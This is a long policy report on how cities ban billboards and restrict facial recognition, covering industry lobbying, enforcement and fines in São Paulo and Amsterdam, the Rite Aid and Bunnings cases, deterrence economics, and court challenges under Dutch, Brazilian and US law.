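Companies can oppose a ban without a public campaign if they can worry the officials who manage the budget. DW's *Why is Amsterdam banning ads for meat?* (2026), citing DeSmog, a site that investigates climate lobbying, reports that JCDecaux lobbied against Amsterdam's ban on fossil fuel and meat advertisements and warned of "far-reaching financial and legal consequences". The city's own advertising space includes 1,350 bus shelter panels, 470 freestanding panels and 225 metro screens, so a change in what operators may sell there affects 2,045 sites at once.

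The warning was shrewd because the responsible alderman had the same concerns and wanted to act through contracts. But in 2025 the court in The Hague had upheld that city's ban, rejecting travel companies' arguments that it violated free speech and EU trade law, so the legal part of the warning was much weaker by the time Amsterdam's council voted in January 2026. The financial part was also weaker than it would have been against a ban on all outdoor advertising, because JCDecaux could still sell the space to other advertisers. The council passed the ban despite objections from conservative politicians that it restricted people's freedom and from other critics that it was symbolic.

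### Portland bans private facial recognition

Portland, Oregon, met much less resistance than Inglewood's campaigners did when it became the first American city to stop private businesses from using facial recognition. On 9 September 2020 its council unanimously passed two ordinances that Mayor Ted Wheeler and Commissioner Jo Ann Hardesty had promoted. One immediately barred city departments, including the police, from using the technology. The other barred private organisations from using it in places open to the public, such as shops, restaurants and hotels, from 1 January 2021.

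The rule for businesses has three exceptions. A company may use facial recognition where another law requires it, people may unlock their own phones and computers with it, and social media apps may detect faces automatically. The ordinance's definition of the technology covers software that detects or characterises facial features as well as software that identifies people, so it might include some audience measurement. But the ordinance defines face recognition as a search for a match among stored images, and a company whose screens only estimated ages could argue that they never search for a match.

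Amazon, which sold a facial recognition service called Rekognition, was the best-known company to lobby on the ban. It spent $24,000, according to city lobbying records that the journalist Kate Kaye reported for the magazine OneZero. That was less than 1 per cent of what the two sides spent in Inglewood, although Amazon could have afforded far more. Local business and banking groups also asked for wider exceptions to the ban, largely on security grounds, and got almost none of what they wanted.

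One reason is that very few businesses in Portland had anything to lose from a ban. The best-known user of facial recognition was Jacksons, a chain of convenience stores, which had cameras at some doors that checked customers' faces before letting them in. Other shopkeepers had no equipment to remove, and neither they nor the city earned anything from the technology. Portland's councillors could therefore act without facing objections from thousands of small businesses, which had worried councillors in São Paulo.

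The timing also helped. In December 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported that many algorithms produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. Protests against police violence then filled Portland's streets for most of the summer of 2020. In June Amazon suspended sales of Rekognition, its facial recognition software, to the police for a year, which made it harder to argue that the technology was ready. In a quieter year, the council might have listened more to the police or the banks.

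In 2021, Baltimore's council banned private businesses and most city agencies from using facial recognition. The ban left out the police, who were legally under state control, and was set to expire at the end of 2022. The Security Industry Association, a trade body, still opposed it. Baltimore's case shows that the industry may oppose a ban even when it leaves out the police, though leaving them out does remove the opponent voters are most likely to trust.

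### Governments as lobbyists in Brussels

When the European Union wrote its limits on live facial recognition, the police and interior ministries had a much more direct role. The European Commission's draft of April 2021 would have banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, but with exceptions much like those in the final Act. Two months later the EU's data protection authorities called for a ban without exceptions. So did Reclaim Your Face, a coalition of civil rights groups, but its official petition fell far short of the million signatures it needed.

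The draft then went to the Council of the EU and the European Parliament, which had to agree on a text. The Council, which represents national governments, adopted a position in December 2022 that widened the exceptions and excluded national security from the Act. The Parliament voted for a complete ban in June 2023, after members rejected an attempt by the centre-right group to restore the exceptions. That December, after about three days of talks, the Parliament's negotiators gave up the complete ban in return for conditions such as prior permission from a court and a fixed list of crimes.

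In January 2025 the journalists' group Investigate Europe reported on more than 100 documents from the negotiations, including minutes of meetings between national ambassadors. It found that France, supported by several other governments, had led the effort to loosen the bans and had insisted on excluding security and defence. During the negotiations France was preparing for the 2024 Olympics in Paris, and its parliament had passed a law that allowed software to look for suspicious events in camera footage at the Games, though not to recognise faces.

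Nobody can reliably estimate how much was spent on lobbying over these particular rules. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate influence, calculated in 2023 that technology companies were spending €113 million a year on lobbying the EU. But companies declare only a yearly total for all subjects, and on the AI Act the largest firms fought hardest over general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT. Governments declare no lobbying spending because they take part in the negotiations themselves. São Paulo's billboard companies had to lobby councillors from outside, whereas the governments that wanted live facial recognition helped write the law that restricts it.

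### Which arguments moved votes

It is hard to know why a councillor or a voter chose one side, and campaigners usually credit their own best argument. The results at least show which arguments failed. São Paulo's council passed its ban despite forecasts of lost jobs, and nobody said much about jobs in Portland, where hardly any depended on facial recognition.

| Argument against limits | Used against advertising bans | Used against limits on facial recognition | Apparent effect |
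|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | São Paulo | Rarely | Failed in São Paulo |
| City revenue | Geneva, Inglewood, Amsterdam | Little to lose so far | Probably mattered in Geneva, failed in Amsterdam |
| Free speech | São Paulo, the Netherlands | Weak | More useful to companies in court than in votes |
| Safety | Rarely, since distracted drivers are a reason for a ban | The main argument | Kept the exceptions in the EU's AI Act |

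Lost city revenue is probably the industry's strongest argument against an advertising ban, because mayors often make it themselves and the public can see what the money pays for, such as pothole repairs. Councils do not yet face this argument over facial analysis, but they could if a street furniture company offered a city more money for permission to measure audiences with cameras. A council that wants to ban such cameras would do well to vote before its budget includes that money.

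Safety is the argument most likely to defeat limits on facial recognition. The exceptions in the AI Act match the cases that police forces commonly cite. Opponents of a billboard ban had no comparable argument, because councillors did not have to justify removing an advertisement to a crime victim's family.

Opinion polls show that people accept facial recognition much more readily from the police than from advertisers or shops. In a 2019 survey by the Pew Research Center, 59 per cent of US adults found it acceptable for the police to use the technology to assess security threats in public places. Only 15 per cent accepted advertisers using it to see how people respond to public advertising displays. In Britain the same year, the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, found that about seven in ten people would accept police use in public places if it helped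 reduce crime, while 77 per cent were uncomfortable with shops using it to track customers.

Support for police use of the technology was not overwhelming, though. When Pew asked in late 2021 whether widespread police use would be good for society, 46 per cent said yes, 27 per cent said no, and the rest were unsure. Opinion may have changed since, as police now use the technology much more.

Judging by the 2019 figures, campaigners could lose support by putting both uses into one measure. If everyone who accepts a use voted against banning it, a ban on advertisers' cameras could win up to 85 per cent of the vote, but a measure that also covered the police could win at most 41 per cent. Real voters are less consistent, and some would accept a technology and still want limits on it, but a 44-point gap is still a good reason to hold separate votes.

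San Francisco's voters have shown how much support the police can bring to a campaign against restrictions. In March 2024 about 54 per cent of them approved Proposition E, which Mayor London Breed had put on the ballot amid complaints about crime. It let the police use new surveillance technology for up to a year before submitting a policy on it to the city's elected supervisors, who had voted 8 to 1 for the facial recognition ban in 2019. Holding separate votes on private and police cameras would also have a drawback, because if a city bans shops' and advertisers' cameras first, the campaign for limits on the police loses the part of its case that most people already accept.

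## Checking compliance and punishing breaches

Passing a ban doesn't remove signs by itself. Before 2007, São Paulo fined owners 1,000 reais for an illegal billboard, and officials could remove such billboards only from public land. The Clean City Law changed both rules, and the city enforced the new ones strictly for six years.

### Fines in São Paulo

*Lei nº 14.223, de 26 de setembro de 2006* (Prefeitura de São Paulo, 2006) set a first fine of R$10,000 for each irregular sign, plus R$1,000 for every square metre above four. A standard billboard of 27 square metres brought a fine of R$33,000, 33 times the old one. If the sign stayed up, the city doubled the fine and reimposed it every 15 days until the sign came down. NYC Global Partners reported daily fines of up to $4,500, but the law has daily fines only for signs that pose an immediate danger. The city could also remove a sign from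 private land and bill the owner.

Under the law, the city could fine the billboard company, the owner or occupier of the site, the advertiser, the installer, the maintenance firm and the engineers who had signed off the structure for any billboard still standing after the deadline. An inspector who couldn't trace a company that used a copied licence number could still find the landowner. The fines gave even landowners who cared nothing about advertising good reason to want the billboard gone, and gave advertisers good reason not to book it. The city also listed people who stuck posters on lamp posts or trees on its website, under the label "citizen not responsible for the city".

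Reports of the early results conflict. Herro, in *Sao Paulo bans outdoor ads in fight against pollution*, credited the law with removing about 15,000 billboards and bringing in more than $8 million in fines. NYC Global Partners says the city removed 1,500 billboards, though its timeline for 2007 gives the number as "thousands". The smaller figure may cover only the billboards the city took down itself, or it may be a misprint. A first fine was R$10,000, or roughly $5,000 in 2007. At that rate, $8 million is at most about 1,600 first fines, so most owners evidently removed their billboards without being fined.

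More than thirty district offices carried out the city's inspections alongside plenty of other work, so Kassab created the post of Clean City manager. Its holder, José Rubens Domingues, could demand results from the district heads, according to *Haddad afrouxa fiscalização da Lei Cidade Limpa e lojas fazem ‘gambiarra’* (Rodrigues, 2013), a report for the newspaper O Estado de S. Paulo. By 2011 inspectors were carrying out weekly raids. The campaign peaked in 2012, when a joint operation with the civil police led to arrests for fly-posting.

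The city enforced the law against public bodies too. In 2012 it fined the state-controlled metro company R$800,000 because fences around a future station carried the metro's symbol. A councillor then proposed exempting the signs of public companies, arguing that the fences were there for public safety (Câmara Municipal de São Paulo's *Justificativa PL 674/2013* (2013)).

### Ninety per cent fewer fines

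Fernando Haddad, of the Workers' Party, won the 2012 election and took office as mayor in January 2013. The city issued 2,265 fines under the Clean City Law from January to August 2012 but only 226 in the same months of 2013, less than one a month for each district. Domingues's old post was empty. At the minimum of R$10,000 per fine, their total value fell from at least R$22.7 million to about R$2.3 million.

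The new administration said people were obeying the law better and that inspections continued. To check, Rodrigues toured the centre, west and south of the city with Regina Monteiro, the architect who devised the law. They found banners, easels and cloth signs outside shops, fly-posters on lamp posts everywhere they went, shop signs mounted on oversized panels in Bom Retiro, and window advertisements less than a metre behind the glass on Rua Teodoro Sampaio. Monteiro also objected to advertising on buses run by a state company, which replied that the city's law didn't apply to it.

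Monteiro had run the programme for the previous mayor, so she had a reason to find it in decline. A tour in September 2013 can't show that there were fewer breaches a year earlier, and 2012 was the peak of the campaign, so any later year would look lax by comparison. Even so, the official explanation is hard to believe. The law was already six years old, and breaches by shopkeepers would have had to fall by about 90% within months of a change of mayor. If a reporter can find breaches in several districts on one tour, an average district should find more than one a month.

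The number of inspections would help to settle the matter, because there can be few fines either when people comply or when nobody checks. If inspectors made as many visits in 2013 as in 2012 and found a tenth of the breaches, Haddad's officials were right.

### Amsterdam and Chennai

Amsterdam's ban on fossil fuel and meat advertising began without anyone to enforce it. The city's executive had foreseen this in March 2025, when Gemeente Amsterdam advised the council against a by-law, partly because the city would need staff to judge the content of advertisements and act on breaches. In another paper, Gemeente Amsterdam noted that the original proposal named no source of funding and that the city still had to arrange enforcement.

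The council passed the by-law anyway. In May 2026 De Telegraaf reported that the proposal had included no money to carry it out, so there would be no enforcement in 2026. GeenStijl's *Amsterdam slaat internationaal pleefiguur met verbod op vlees- en vliegreclames, handhaaft niks* (2026), a blog post that mocks the ban, quotes the passage. NL Times also dates the first fines to 1 January 2027, but calls the delay a period of adjustment. Green Queen's *In Amsterdam, Meat & Fossil Fuel Ads Are Now Officially Banned* reports, citing the New York Times, that 2026 is largely a grace period but violators could still face fines. Burger King's lookalike burgers appeared in the second month of the ban.

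A grace period can be sensible, and other cities plan one. The executive of the Dutch city of Deventer proposed three months without enforcement after its fossil advertising ban takes effect (Gemeente Deventer (2026)). Amsterdam's grace period lasts eight months, and the missing budget suggests the city didn't choose it purely to help advertisers adjust.

Amsterdam will also have fewer people to fine than São Paulo did. The by-law (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2026) forbids whoever holds the rights to a property to use it, or let others use it, for the banned advertising, but doesn't mention the advertiser. The city's executive had warned that the article being amended didn't cover all advertising in the city, and that the articles on street objects and vehicles would need changing too. The by-law amends only the one article, so a company facing a fine for an advertisement on a tram could argue that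 the ban doesn't cover it.

In theory, an inspector looking at 100 panels a day could see all 2,045 of Amsterdam's shelter panels, free-standing panels and metro screens in about four weeks, although many posters would change in that time. Because a few operators run most of the sites, the city could ask them for their booking lists instead. The city may have more trouble with people who have no contract to lose. On 4 December 2026, Drimble's *Ze zijn terug op straat* (2026) carried a headline from the newspaper Het Parool announcing the return of digital carts with flickering advertisements, which Amsterdam banned years ago.

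Hoardings and banners remained in Chennai for many years after the 2009 ban on new ones. In September 2019 an illegal banner for a wedding in a local politician's family fell on Subashri, a 23-year-old software engineer riding her scooter, and a water tanker ran over her. The Madras High Court had repeatedly ordered officials to stop such banners, and its judges asked how much more blood the state needed. The banner wasn't a commercial billboard, so her death is better evidence about enforcement in general than about the 2009 rule. But anyone on that road could see the banner, and for the officials responsible, removing it would have meant confronting a member of the state's governing party.

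### San Francisco's police ask other forces

San Francisco's 2019 ban on facial recognition forbids city departments to use the technology or information that others obtained with it. But in May 2024 the Washington Post reported that San Francisco police officers had asked outside agencies to run at least five facial recognition searches since the ban. The police department said that none produced a match, that the requests broke the city's rules and that it hadn't authorised them. It wouldn't say whether it had disciplined anyone.

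Police in Austin, Texas, which restricted the technology in 2020, had received the results of at least 13 searches from a neighbouring force, and some appeared to identify a suspect. The Post found these cases in emails and other police records. People in the street can't see a search being run, and the force that runs it isn't breaking its own rules.

These are small numbers over four or five years, so the ban probably stopped most searches. They are also a minimum, because an officer who telephones a friend in another force leaves less evidence than one who sends an email. San Francisco's ordinance lets residents ask a court to stop a breach, but that is little use once a search is over. Fines wouldn't help much either, since the city would be paying itself. A better penalty would be to bar prosecutors from using evidence that a forbidden search led to. Officers ask for searches to solve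 cases, and under that rule a search could ruin the case. Voters loosened other parts of the city's surveillance law two months before the Post's report.

### Rite Aid and Bunnings

Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of its American pharmacies from 2012 to 2020. Staff and contractors built a watchlist of suspected shoplifters, often from blurred security footage or phone pictures, and the system alerted employees when it detected a match. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, found that the system had produced thousands of false matches. In five days it generated more than 900 alerts for a single person on the list, in over 130 stores from New York to Seattle. Employees followed customers, searched them, or accused them in front of their families, and in one case they searched an 11-year-old girl. False matches were more likely in stores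 in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods.

Rite Aid had told employees not to reveal the system to customers. Reuters exposed it in July 2020, and the company switched it off. The FTC issued its order in December 2023, more than three years later. Besides the five-year ban and the duty to delete data, the order requires safeguards and outside assessment if Rite Aid ever uses such a system again. It imposed no fine. The company was already in bankruptcy and has since closed all its stores, so the order restrained it only briefly.

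Bunnings, an Australian hardware chain, scanned the faces of everyone who entered 63 of its stores between November 2018 and November 2021. The software compared each face with a list of people whom the company linked to theft, violence or threats. If there was no match, it deleted the face data after an average of 4.17 milliseconds. The consumer group CHOICE made the practice public in June 2022, after reading retailers' privacy policies and visiting their stores. In November 2024 Australia's privacy commissioner, Carly Kind, ruled that Bunnings had collected sensitive information without consent and had failed to inform customers properly about it. She ordered Bunnings not to repeat the practice, but didn't fine it.

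Bunnings appealed, and in February 2026 the Administrative Review Tribunal reversed the most important part of her ruling. It agreed that the company had collected sensitive information, however briefly, but decided that the law allowed this without consent because of the serious crime and violence in the stores. It upheld the findings that Bunnings hadn't given customers proper notice. Australian retailers can therefore probably use a watchlist if they have a serious crime problem and tell customers clearly what they are doing, which leaves the notice by the door as the main requirement to enforce.

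| Case | Who exposed it | How long it ran | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadillac Fairview | A visitor who photographed a faulty screen | Two months in 2018, after a test in 2017 | None |
| Rite Aid | Reuters | About eight years | Five-year ban, no fine |
| Bunnings | CHOICE | About three years, on the commissioner's dates | Order not to repeat it, partly overturned |
| San Francisco police | Washington Post | At least five searches between 2019 and 2024 | None made public |

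No inspector discovered any of these, so a company that kept quiet had little to fear. Regulators may be able to find facial analysis, but few of them were looking.

### When breaking the rule pays

The economist Gary Becker set out the basic calculation in 1968. Suppose a company gains g a day by breaking a rule, has a chance p of being caught on any given day, and pays a fine F if it is. Breaking the rule pays when

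g > p × F.

Suppose a 27-square-metre billboard and face analysis software behind an ordinary advertising screen each earn their owner an extra R$300 a day. Suppose also that both carry a fine of R$33,000, São Paulo's first fine for a billboard of that size. Neighbours and inspectors can see the billboard, so its owner has a 1 in 20 chance of a fine each day. Nobody can see the software, so its owner's chance is 1 in 1,000. The expected fine is therefore R$1,650 a day for the billboard, which is more than it earns, but only R$33 a day for the software. The earnings and chances are invented, but the gap between the two chances is plausible.

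| Device | Chance of a fine per day | Expected fine per day | Result for the owner per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billboard, frequent checks | 1 in 20 | R$1,650 | Loses R$1,350 |
| Billboard, a tenth of the checks | 1 in 200 | R$165 | Gains R$135 |
| Hidden software | 1 in 1,000 | R$33 | Gains R$267 |

The middle row shows roughly what would have happened in São Paulo in 2013 if fewer fines were issued because there were fewer inspections. Each fine was as large as before, but an illegal billboard that would once have lost money on average would now have made a profit.

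A city could make the hidden software unprofitable by raising the fine above R$300 / 0.001 = R$300,000. Or it could keep the fine at R$33,000 and raise the daily chance of detection to 300 / 33,000, about 0.9 per cent, by checking each device about once every 110 days. For 1,000 screens, that means about nine inspections every day.

São Paulo's repeat fines would do little to deter hidden devices, because they start only after an owner has been caught. After the first fine, the owner is charged R$66,000 every 15 days, or R$4,400 a day. That is far more than a billboard earns, so an owner who has been caught will take it down. For hidden devices it makes more sense to charge for every day of the breach, counted back to its start. Suppose the fine is R$1,000 a day and the company thinks it has a 40 per cent chance of eventually being caught. Its expected fine is R$400 for each day the software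 runs, which is more than the R$300 a day it earns. The total fine also grows the longer the breach goes undiscovered, but the city has to be able to prove when the software started.

High fines have limits too. The EU's AI Act allows up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the prohibitions in Article 5, though each country decides whether to fine its own public bodies. A company can't pay more than it has, and courts are reluctant to bankrupt a shopkeeper over one screen. Many managers also don't weigh the expected fine against the gain from breaking the rule. They may comply because they think they should or because they fear bad publicity, which in Becker's terms is part of the fine.

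### Logs, audits and licences

A log is the obvious way to prove when software started. For each session, it should record the start and end times, software version, threshold, watchlist and who acted on any alert. The AI Act will require much of this for remote biometric identification systems. For police, the log should also name the officer and force that requested each search. Such a record would have revealed San Francisco's requests without a reporter having to uncover them.

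Owners could edit a log before an inspection. A standard defence is for the software to add to each entry a short code, called a hash, computed from that entry and the previous code. If somebody alters an old entry, its code and all the later ones no longer match. The owner sends the latest code to the regulator every night, so the owner can't recompute the whole series without the regulator noticing. This doesn't help if the owner runs a second program that writes no log. Cadillac Fairview said it didn't know about Mappedin's database of five million face records.

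So inspectors still have to open some of the devices to check which programs are installed, what the device sends over the network and what it stores. A city could learn a good deal from a small random sample. Suppose 50 of 1,000 screens run forbidden software and an inspector checks 60 at random. The chance of finding at least one offender is about 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or 95 per cent, but on average the inspector finds only three of the 50. Sixty visits a year would show whether the rule is working but would do little to deter the owners of the other 47. São Paulo could have checked a similar sample of shopfronts each year to find out whether its shopkeepers really had become more obedient.

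Displaying a licence number can make part of the breach visible again. São Paulo's law requires shop signs to carry their licence number, legible from the street. A city could ban cameras in advertising screens unless the screen displays a number that passers-by can look up to see what the camera may do. A lens with no number would then be an offence whatever the camera was doing, and residents could report it as they once reported billboards. Owners could copy numbers, as São Paulo's billboard companies did, so the public record for each number should include the screen's address and a photograph. The rule wouldn't help much with cameras as well hidden as Cadillac Fairview's.

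### Fining the vendor as well as the venue

São Paulo's shared liability would suit facial analysis even better than it suited billboards, because the vendor knows what the software does but may not know what the shop has told its customers, while the shop may never have looked at the software. If each can blame the other, neither has much reason to check. Rite Aid bought a system from a vendor whose contract disclaimed any warranty of accuracy, and then didn't test it properly.

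Vendors are also much easier to find than cameras. Mappedin ran the software in 12 shopping centres, so one inspection at its office could have replaced 12 visits. A city could require vendors to keep a list of every site where they have switched on facial analysis and to hand it over on request. Some vendors will be beyond a regulator's reach. In September 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial recognition database from photographs on the internet, €30.5 million. Clearview replied that it had no business in the Netherlands or the EU and that the decision was unenforceable. The authority can still collect fines from Dutch organisations, and it warned that those using the service could expect heavy ones.

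### Lawsuits in Illinois

Illinois leaves much of the enforcement of its 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act to the people whose data companies collect. The act requires written consent for collecting fingerprints as well as face data. Anyone whose rights a company violates can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent, or $5,000 if it acted intentionally or recklessly, plus legal fees. In a 2019 case about a theme park that had taken a 14-year-old boy's thumbprint, the state's supreme court ruled that claimants needn't show any harm beyond the violation itself. Facebook later paid $650 million to settle a claim over its software for recognising faces in photographs.

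Companies can't easily avoid liability by blaming a contractor. Truck drivers sued the railway BNSF over fingerprint scanners at its Illinois yards, and BNSF answered that another firm, Remprex, had operated them. In 2022 a jury found BNSF liable for 45,600 violations, one per driver, which came to $228 million at $5,000 each. The judge later set aside the amount, and BNSF settled for $75 million.

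Such sums worry even companies that have done little damage. In 2023 the state's supreme court held, in a case against the restaurant chain White Castle, that every scan counted as a separate violation. The company estimated that it could owe its employees more than $17 billion. The legislature changed the law in August 2024 so that a person can recover only once for repeated scans by the same company. Critics say that the law mostly enriches lawyers, and many claimants do receive only a few hundred dollars. But the state has raised both parts of Becker's formula, the fine and the chance of being caught, without hiring any inspectors.

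Lawsuits help catch breaches mainly where people know that a company has collected their data. Many of the Illinois biometric privacy cases concern employees who pressed a finger on a time clock every morning. A shopper who never notices a camera scanning them can hardly sue over it. Shoppers could sue over hidden cameras more often if the law also gave them a right to see the public register and, once they had reasonable grounds for suspicion, the owner's logs.

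## Defending the ban in court

Companies can sue a government over a rule that costs them money, and a court that agrees with them may cancel it. Billboard companies have tried this in São Paulo and across the United States, and travel companies tried it in The Hague. They mainly make four claims: that the city had no power to make the rule, that the rule violates free speech, that it destroys a lawful business, and that it treats similar companies differently or obstructs trade.

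Companies that challenge a ban usually begin by asking for an interim order, which suspends a rule until a court has heard the whole case. Around the start of 2007 a few companies and associations won such orders against the Clean City Law, but the orders were short-lived. *O Estudo da Aplicabilidade da Lei “Cidade Limpa” em Brasília* (Silva, 2007), an undergraduate thesis, quotes the order that let the Associação Comercial de São Paulo, the city's chamber of commerce, keep its billboards up. The judge wrote only that the law seemed to infringe several articles of the constitution.

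Dutch judges need to be much surer than Brazilian judges before they suspend a by-law. In summary proceedings, they can do so only if it clearly conflicts with higher law or basic principles of good governance, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). This difference probably helps explain why companies won at the interim stage in São Paulo and lost in The Hague.

The Hague could enforce its fossil advertising ban from 1 May 2025, so the travel association ANVR and the tour operator TUI went to court in early April. Two travel agencies, D-reizen and Prijsvrij, joined them, and the campaign group Reclame Fossielvrij joined the city's side, according to Duurzaamnieuws. The judge rejected every claim on 25 April. Euronews (2025) described the case as the first court review of a municipal advertising ban of this kind.

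The ruling is provisional. The judge found that the ban was not unmistakably invalid, as the Dutch climate minister stressed in a letter to parliament, Ministerie van Klimaat en Groene Groei's *Kabinetsaanpak Klimaatbeleid* (2025). The companies had four weeks to appeal and could also have started full proceedings. The Climate Litigation Database's *ANVR, TUI, D-reizen, and Prijsvrij v. The Hague* lists the case as decided and mentions no appeal. In December 2025 the minister wrote that the ban remained in force for the time being.

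### No power to make the rule

Brazil's constitution lets municipalities legislate on matters of local interest. The Clean City Law counts airspace as part of the urban landscape and bans advertising on aircraft. Space Airships, which flew an airship advertising Goodyear tyres, argued in court that airspace is a federal matter. This argument concerned one small part of the law, though Silva treats it as proof that the mayor had overstepped.

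In The Hague, the travel companies challenged the whole ban, arguing that climate change was not a local interest and that the city had not explained how removing posters from its own streets would affect the climate, according to van Neck and Wagemakers in *Dutch Court Backs The Hague’s Fossil Fuels Ad Ban*. The judge answered that a municipality may protect the health of its residents and visitors, and that less flying would improve the city's air. The judge added that "every little bit helps", even if the city's contribution might be small on a national or global scale.

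That reasoning could justify local action on almost any global problem, but the ban was modest and covered only advertising visible from public places in the city. The ruling mattered to other cities because many had doubted they could use a by-law. They had tried to limit fossil advertising through contracts instead, according to CMS's *Hague court rules municipalities can ban fossil fuel advertising*.

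### Free speech in the Netherlands and Brazil

The Dutch constitution protects the expression of thoughts and feelings but expressly excludes commercial advertising. The travel companies argued that air travel has ideological aspects, so a ban on advertising it would also suppress non-commercial messages. The judge replied that an advertisement for a cheap flight, unlike an election poster, is plainly meant to sell holidays at a profit.

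The European Convention on Human Rights protects commercial speech, but governments may limit it to meet a "pressing social need". The judge accepted the city's evidence that the ban could help protect health and the climate. The ban also left the companies free to advertise on radio and social media, and to promote their own names and other kinds of travel on the street.

Amsterdam will soon go further than that. Oil companies and airlines can still promote their brands there until the city's contract with JCDecaux ends in 2028, when new terms will forbid all their corporate advertising, according to DeSmog's *Amsterdam Defies Last-Minute Lobbying* (2026). An airline could then no longer display even its name on the city's sites. The city has a separate defense, however, because it would be deciding what to carry on its own advertising space.

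In 1999 a committee of São Paulo's council reviewed a bill to ban advertising completely and concluded that it would breach the constitutional guarantees of free expression and free enterprise (Câmara Municipal de São Paulo, 1999). Seven years later the council passed the Clean City Law anyway.

### The American test for commercial speech

American courts test most limits on advertising in four steps, which the Supreme Court set out in *Central Hudson* in 1980. New York's Public Service Commission had forbidden electricity companies to promote the use of electricity, a rule that dated from the fuel shortage of 1973. The Court asked:

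1. Does the advertisement concern a lawful activity, and is it free of deception? If not, the government may ban it.
2. Does the government have a substantial interest in the restriction?
3. Does the restriction directly advance that interest?
4. Does it restrict more speech than that interest requires?

New York lost on the fourth question because its rule also stopped companies from promoting equipment that would save electricity, such as heat pumps, and the commission had not shown that a narrower rule would fail. In 1989 the Court relaxed this requirement, so a government now needs a reasonable fit between its aim and its rule but doesn't have to find the mildest possible rule. Massachusetts still failed in 2001 because its ban on outdoor advertising for cigars and smokeless tobacco within 1,000 feet of schools and playgrounds covered about 90 per cent of the state's largest cities, which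 left companies few places to address adults.

The last column of the table is an estimate of how a court would treat an American copy of The Hague's by-law.

| Step | New York, electricity | San Diego, commercial billboards | Massachusetts, cigars and smokeless tobacco | Copy of The Hague's ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful and not misleading | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Substantial interest | Saving energy | Road safety and appearance | Protecting children | Climate and health |
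| Directly advances it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| No broader than needed | No | Yes | No | Doubtful |

An American copy would be vulnerable because the list of products includes hybrid cars, which use less petrol than the cars they often replace. Heat pumps created the same weakness in New York's ban. The copy would also have to survive *Reed v. Town of Gilbert*, the 2015 decision on sign content. Lower courts have mostly kept using the *Central Hudson* test for commercial advertising, but a challenger would certainly ask for the tougher test, strict scrutiny. It requires a government to show a compelling interest and a rule drawn narrowly to serve it, and the government usually loses.

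### San Diego's mistake and Austin's billboards

San Diego passed an ordinance in 1972 that banned most billboards but let businesses advertise on their own premises. It also exempted a dozen other kinds of sign, including religious symbols, historical plaques and temporary political posters. Metromedia, which owned many of the city's billboards, sued, and in 1981 the Supreme Court struck down the ordinance by six votes to three.

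Four of the six justices in the majority thought the ordinance's ban on commercial billboards passed all four steps of *Central Hudson*, and the three dissenters would also have upheld it. Those four justices objected to how the ordinance treated non-commercial messages. A baker could advertise bread on a sign outside the bakery but could not use the same space to oppose a war, so the city had given commercial speech more protection than political speech. It had also exempted some subjects, and so had chosen which non-commercial messages people could display.

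A federal court had found a similar fault in Maine's law the year before. American sign codes now often avoid it with a single sentence that allows a non-commercial message wherever the code allows a commercial one. São Paulo's law would have been open to the same challenge in an American court because it sets separate limits for cultural, educational and electoral signs.

Nearly every outright ban depends on a distinction between signs on a business's own premises and signs elsewhere, and Austin's case concerned that distinction. The city did not let owners digitize billboards that advertised things sold elsewhere. Reagan National Advertising argued that an inspector had to read a sign to know which kind it was, so the rule depended on content and needed strict scrutiny. A federal appeals court agreed.

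In 2022 the Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three. The majority held that the rule was about location, because an inspector reads the sign only to see whether it refers to the place where it stands, and the rule applies equally to every subject. The Court sent the case back for the lower court to apply a more lenient test. A different result would have put thousands of local codes at risk, as well as the state laws in Hawaii, Vermont and Maine.

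### Business freedom and property

The interim order for São Paulo's chamber of commerce relied mainly on business freedom. Brazil's constitution guarantees free enterprise and the right to practise any trade, and the judge thought the law seemed to breach both. Clear Channel Outdoor had bought two billboard companies in the city in 2000. It also sued, claiming the ban was unconstitutional, according to *Clean City Law*, an article from the design podcast 99% Invisible. One of its Brazilian directors said in 2007 that the company's business in the city had fallen by 90 per cent.

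In 2008 the state's Court of Justice held that the law was constitutional, after a series of appeals that reached Brazil's Supreme Federal Court, according to Rodrigues. The city could rely on several provisions of national law. Barros (2018), in *A Lei Cidade Limpa e a regulação da poluição visual*, notes that the constitution makes municipalities responsible for the welfare of city residents and gives everyone a right to a balanced environment. A 1981 federal law also defines pollution to include activities that spoil the environment's appearance, so Kassab was using an existing legal category when he called billboards visual pollution. Barros nevertheless considers the city's law excessively restrictive.

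The best argument against the ban came from a judge in a small case decided in 2012. In October 2007, the city had fined two women over a billboard on a property that one owned and the other occupied. They asked only for the advertising company to be fined instead, but the judge cancelled the fine because he found the whole law unconstitutional.

He argued that a city may regulate advertising to protect its appearance but may not abolish it. According to its title, the law was meant to put the elements of the urban landscape in order, but he found that its main effect was to forbid an entire trade, which was out of proportion to that aim. He added that Brazil regulates the advertising profession nationally, so a ban with such large effects was no longer a matter of local interest. He also objected that the ban deprived consumers of information. His decision applied only to the parties, and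 the appeal court had to review it automatically.

The judge's argument is strongest on necessity. If a limit on the number and size of billboards would have cleared the view, the city had no need to ban them all. But São Paulo had tried limits for decades, and by 2006 most of its billboards were illegal. He didn't discuss this history. He also overstated the effect of the ban, because shop signs remained legal and advertisers could move to other media. His view would be more persuasive in a city where companies had mostly obeyed the earlier limits.

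In The Hague, the travel companies relied on the freedom to conduct a business in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The judge held that the Charter did not apply, because the city was not carrying out EU law, and that the claim would have failed anyway. He did not discuss property rights. *Hague court upholds a municipal ban on fossil fuel ads* argues that a contract to use advertising space hardly counts as property. Owners of advertising structures have a better claim, and Poland's Constitutional Tribunal upheld one in 2023 because the law gave owners of lawful billboards no compensation.

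### Unequal treatment and barriers to trade

The judge in the chamber of commerce's case also cited an article of the constitution that limits the state's power to run businesses. That objection became somewhat stronger in 2012, when the city, which had banned one form of street advertising, gave JCDecaux the exclusive right to sell another. Polish billboard companies have made a similar complaint about Kraków, and the EU's Court of Justice now has to rule on it.

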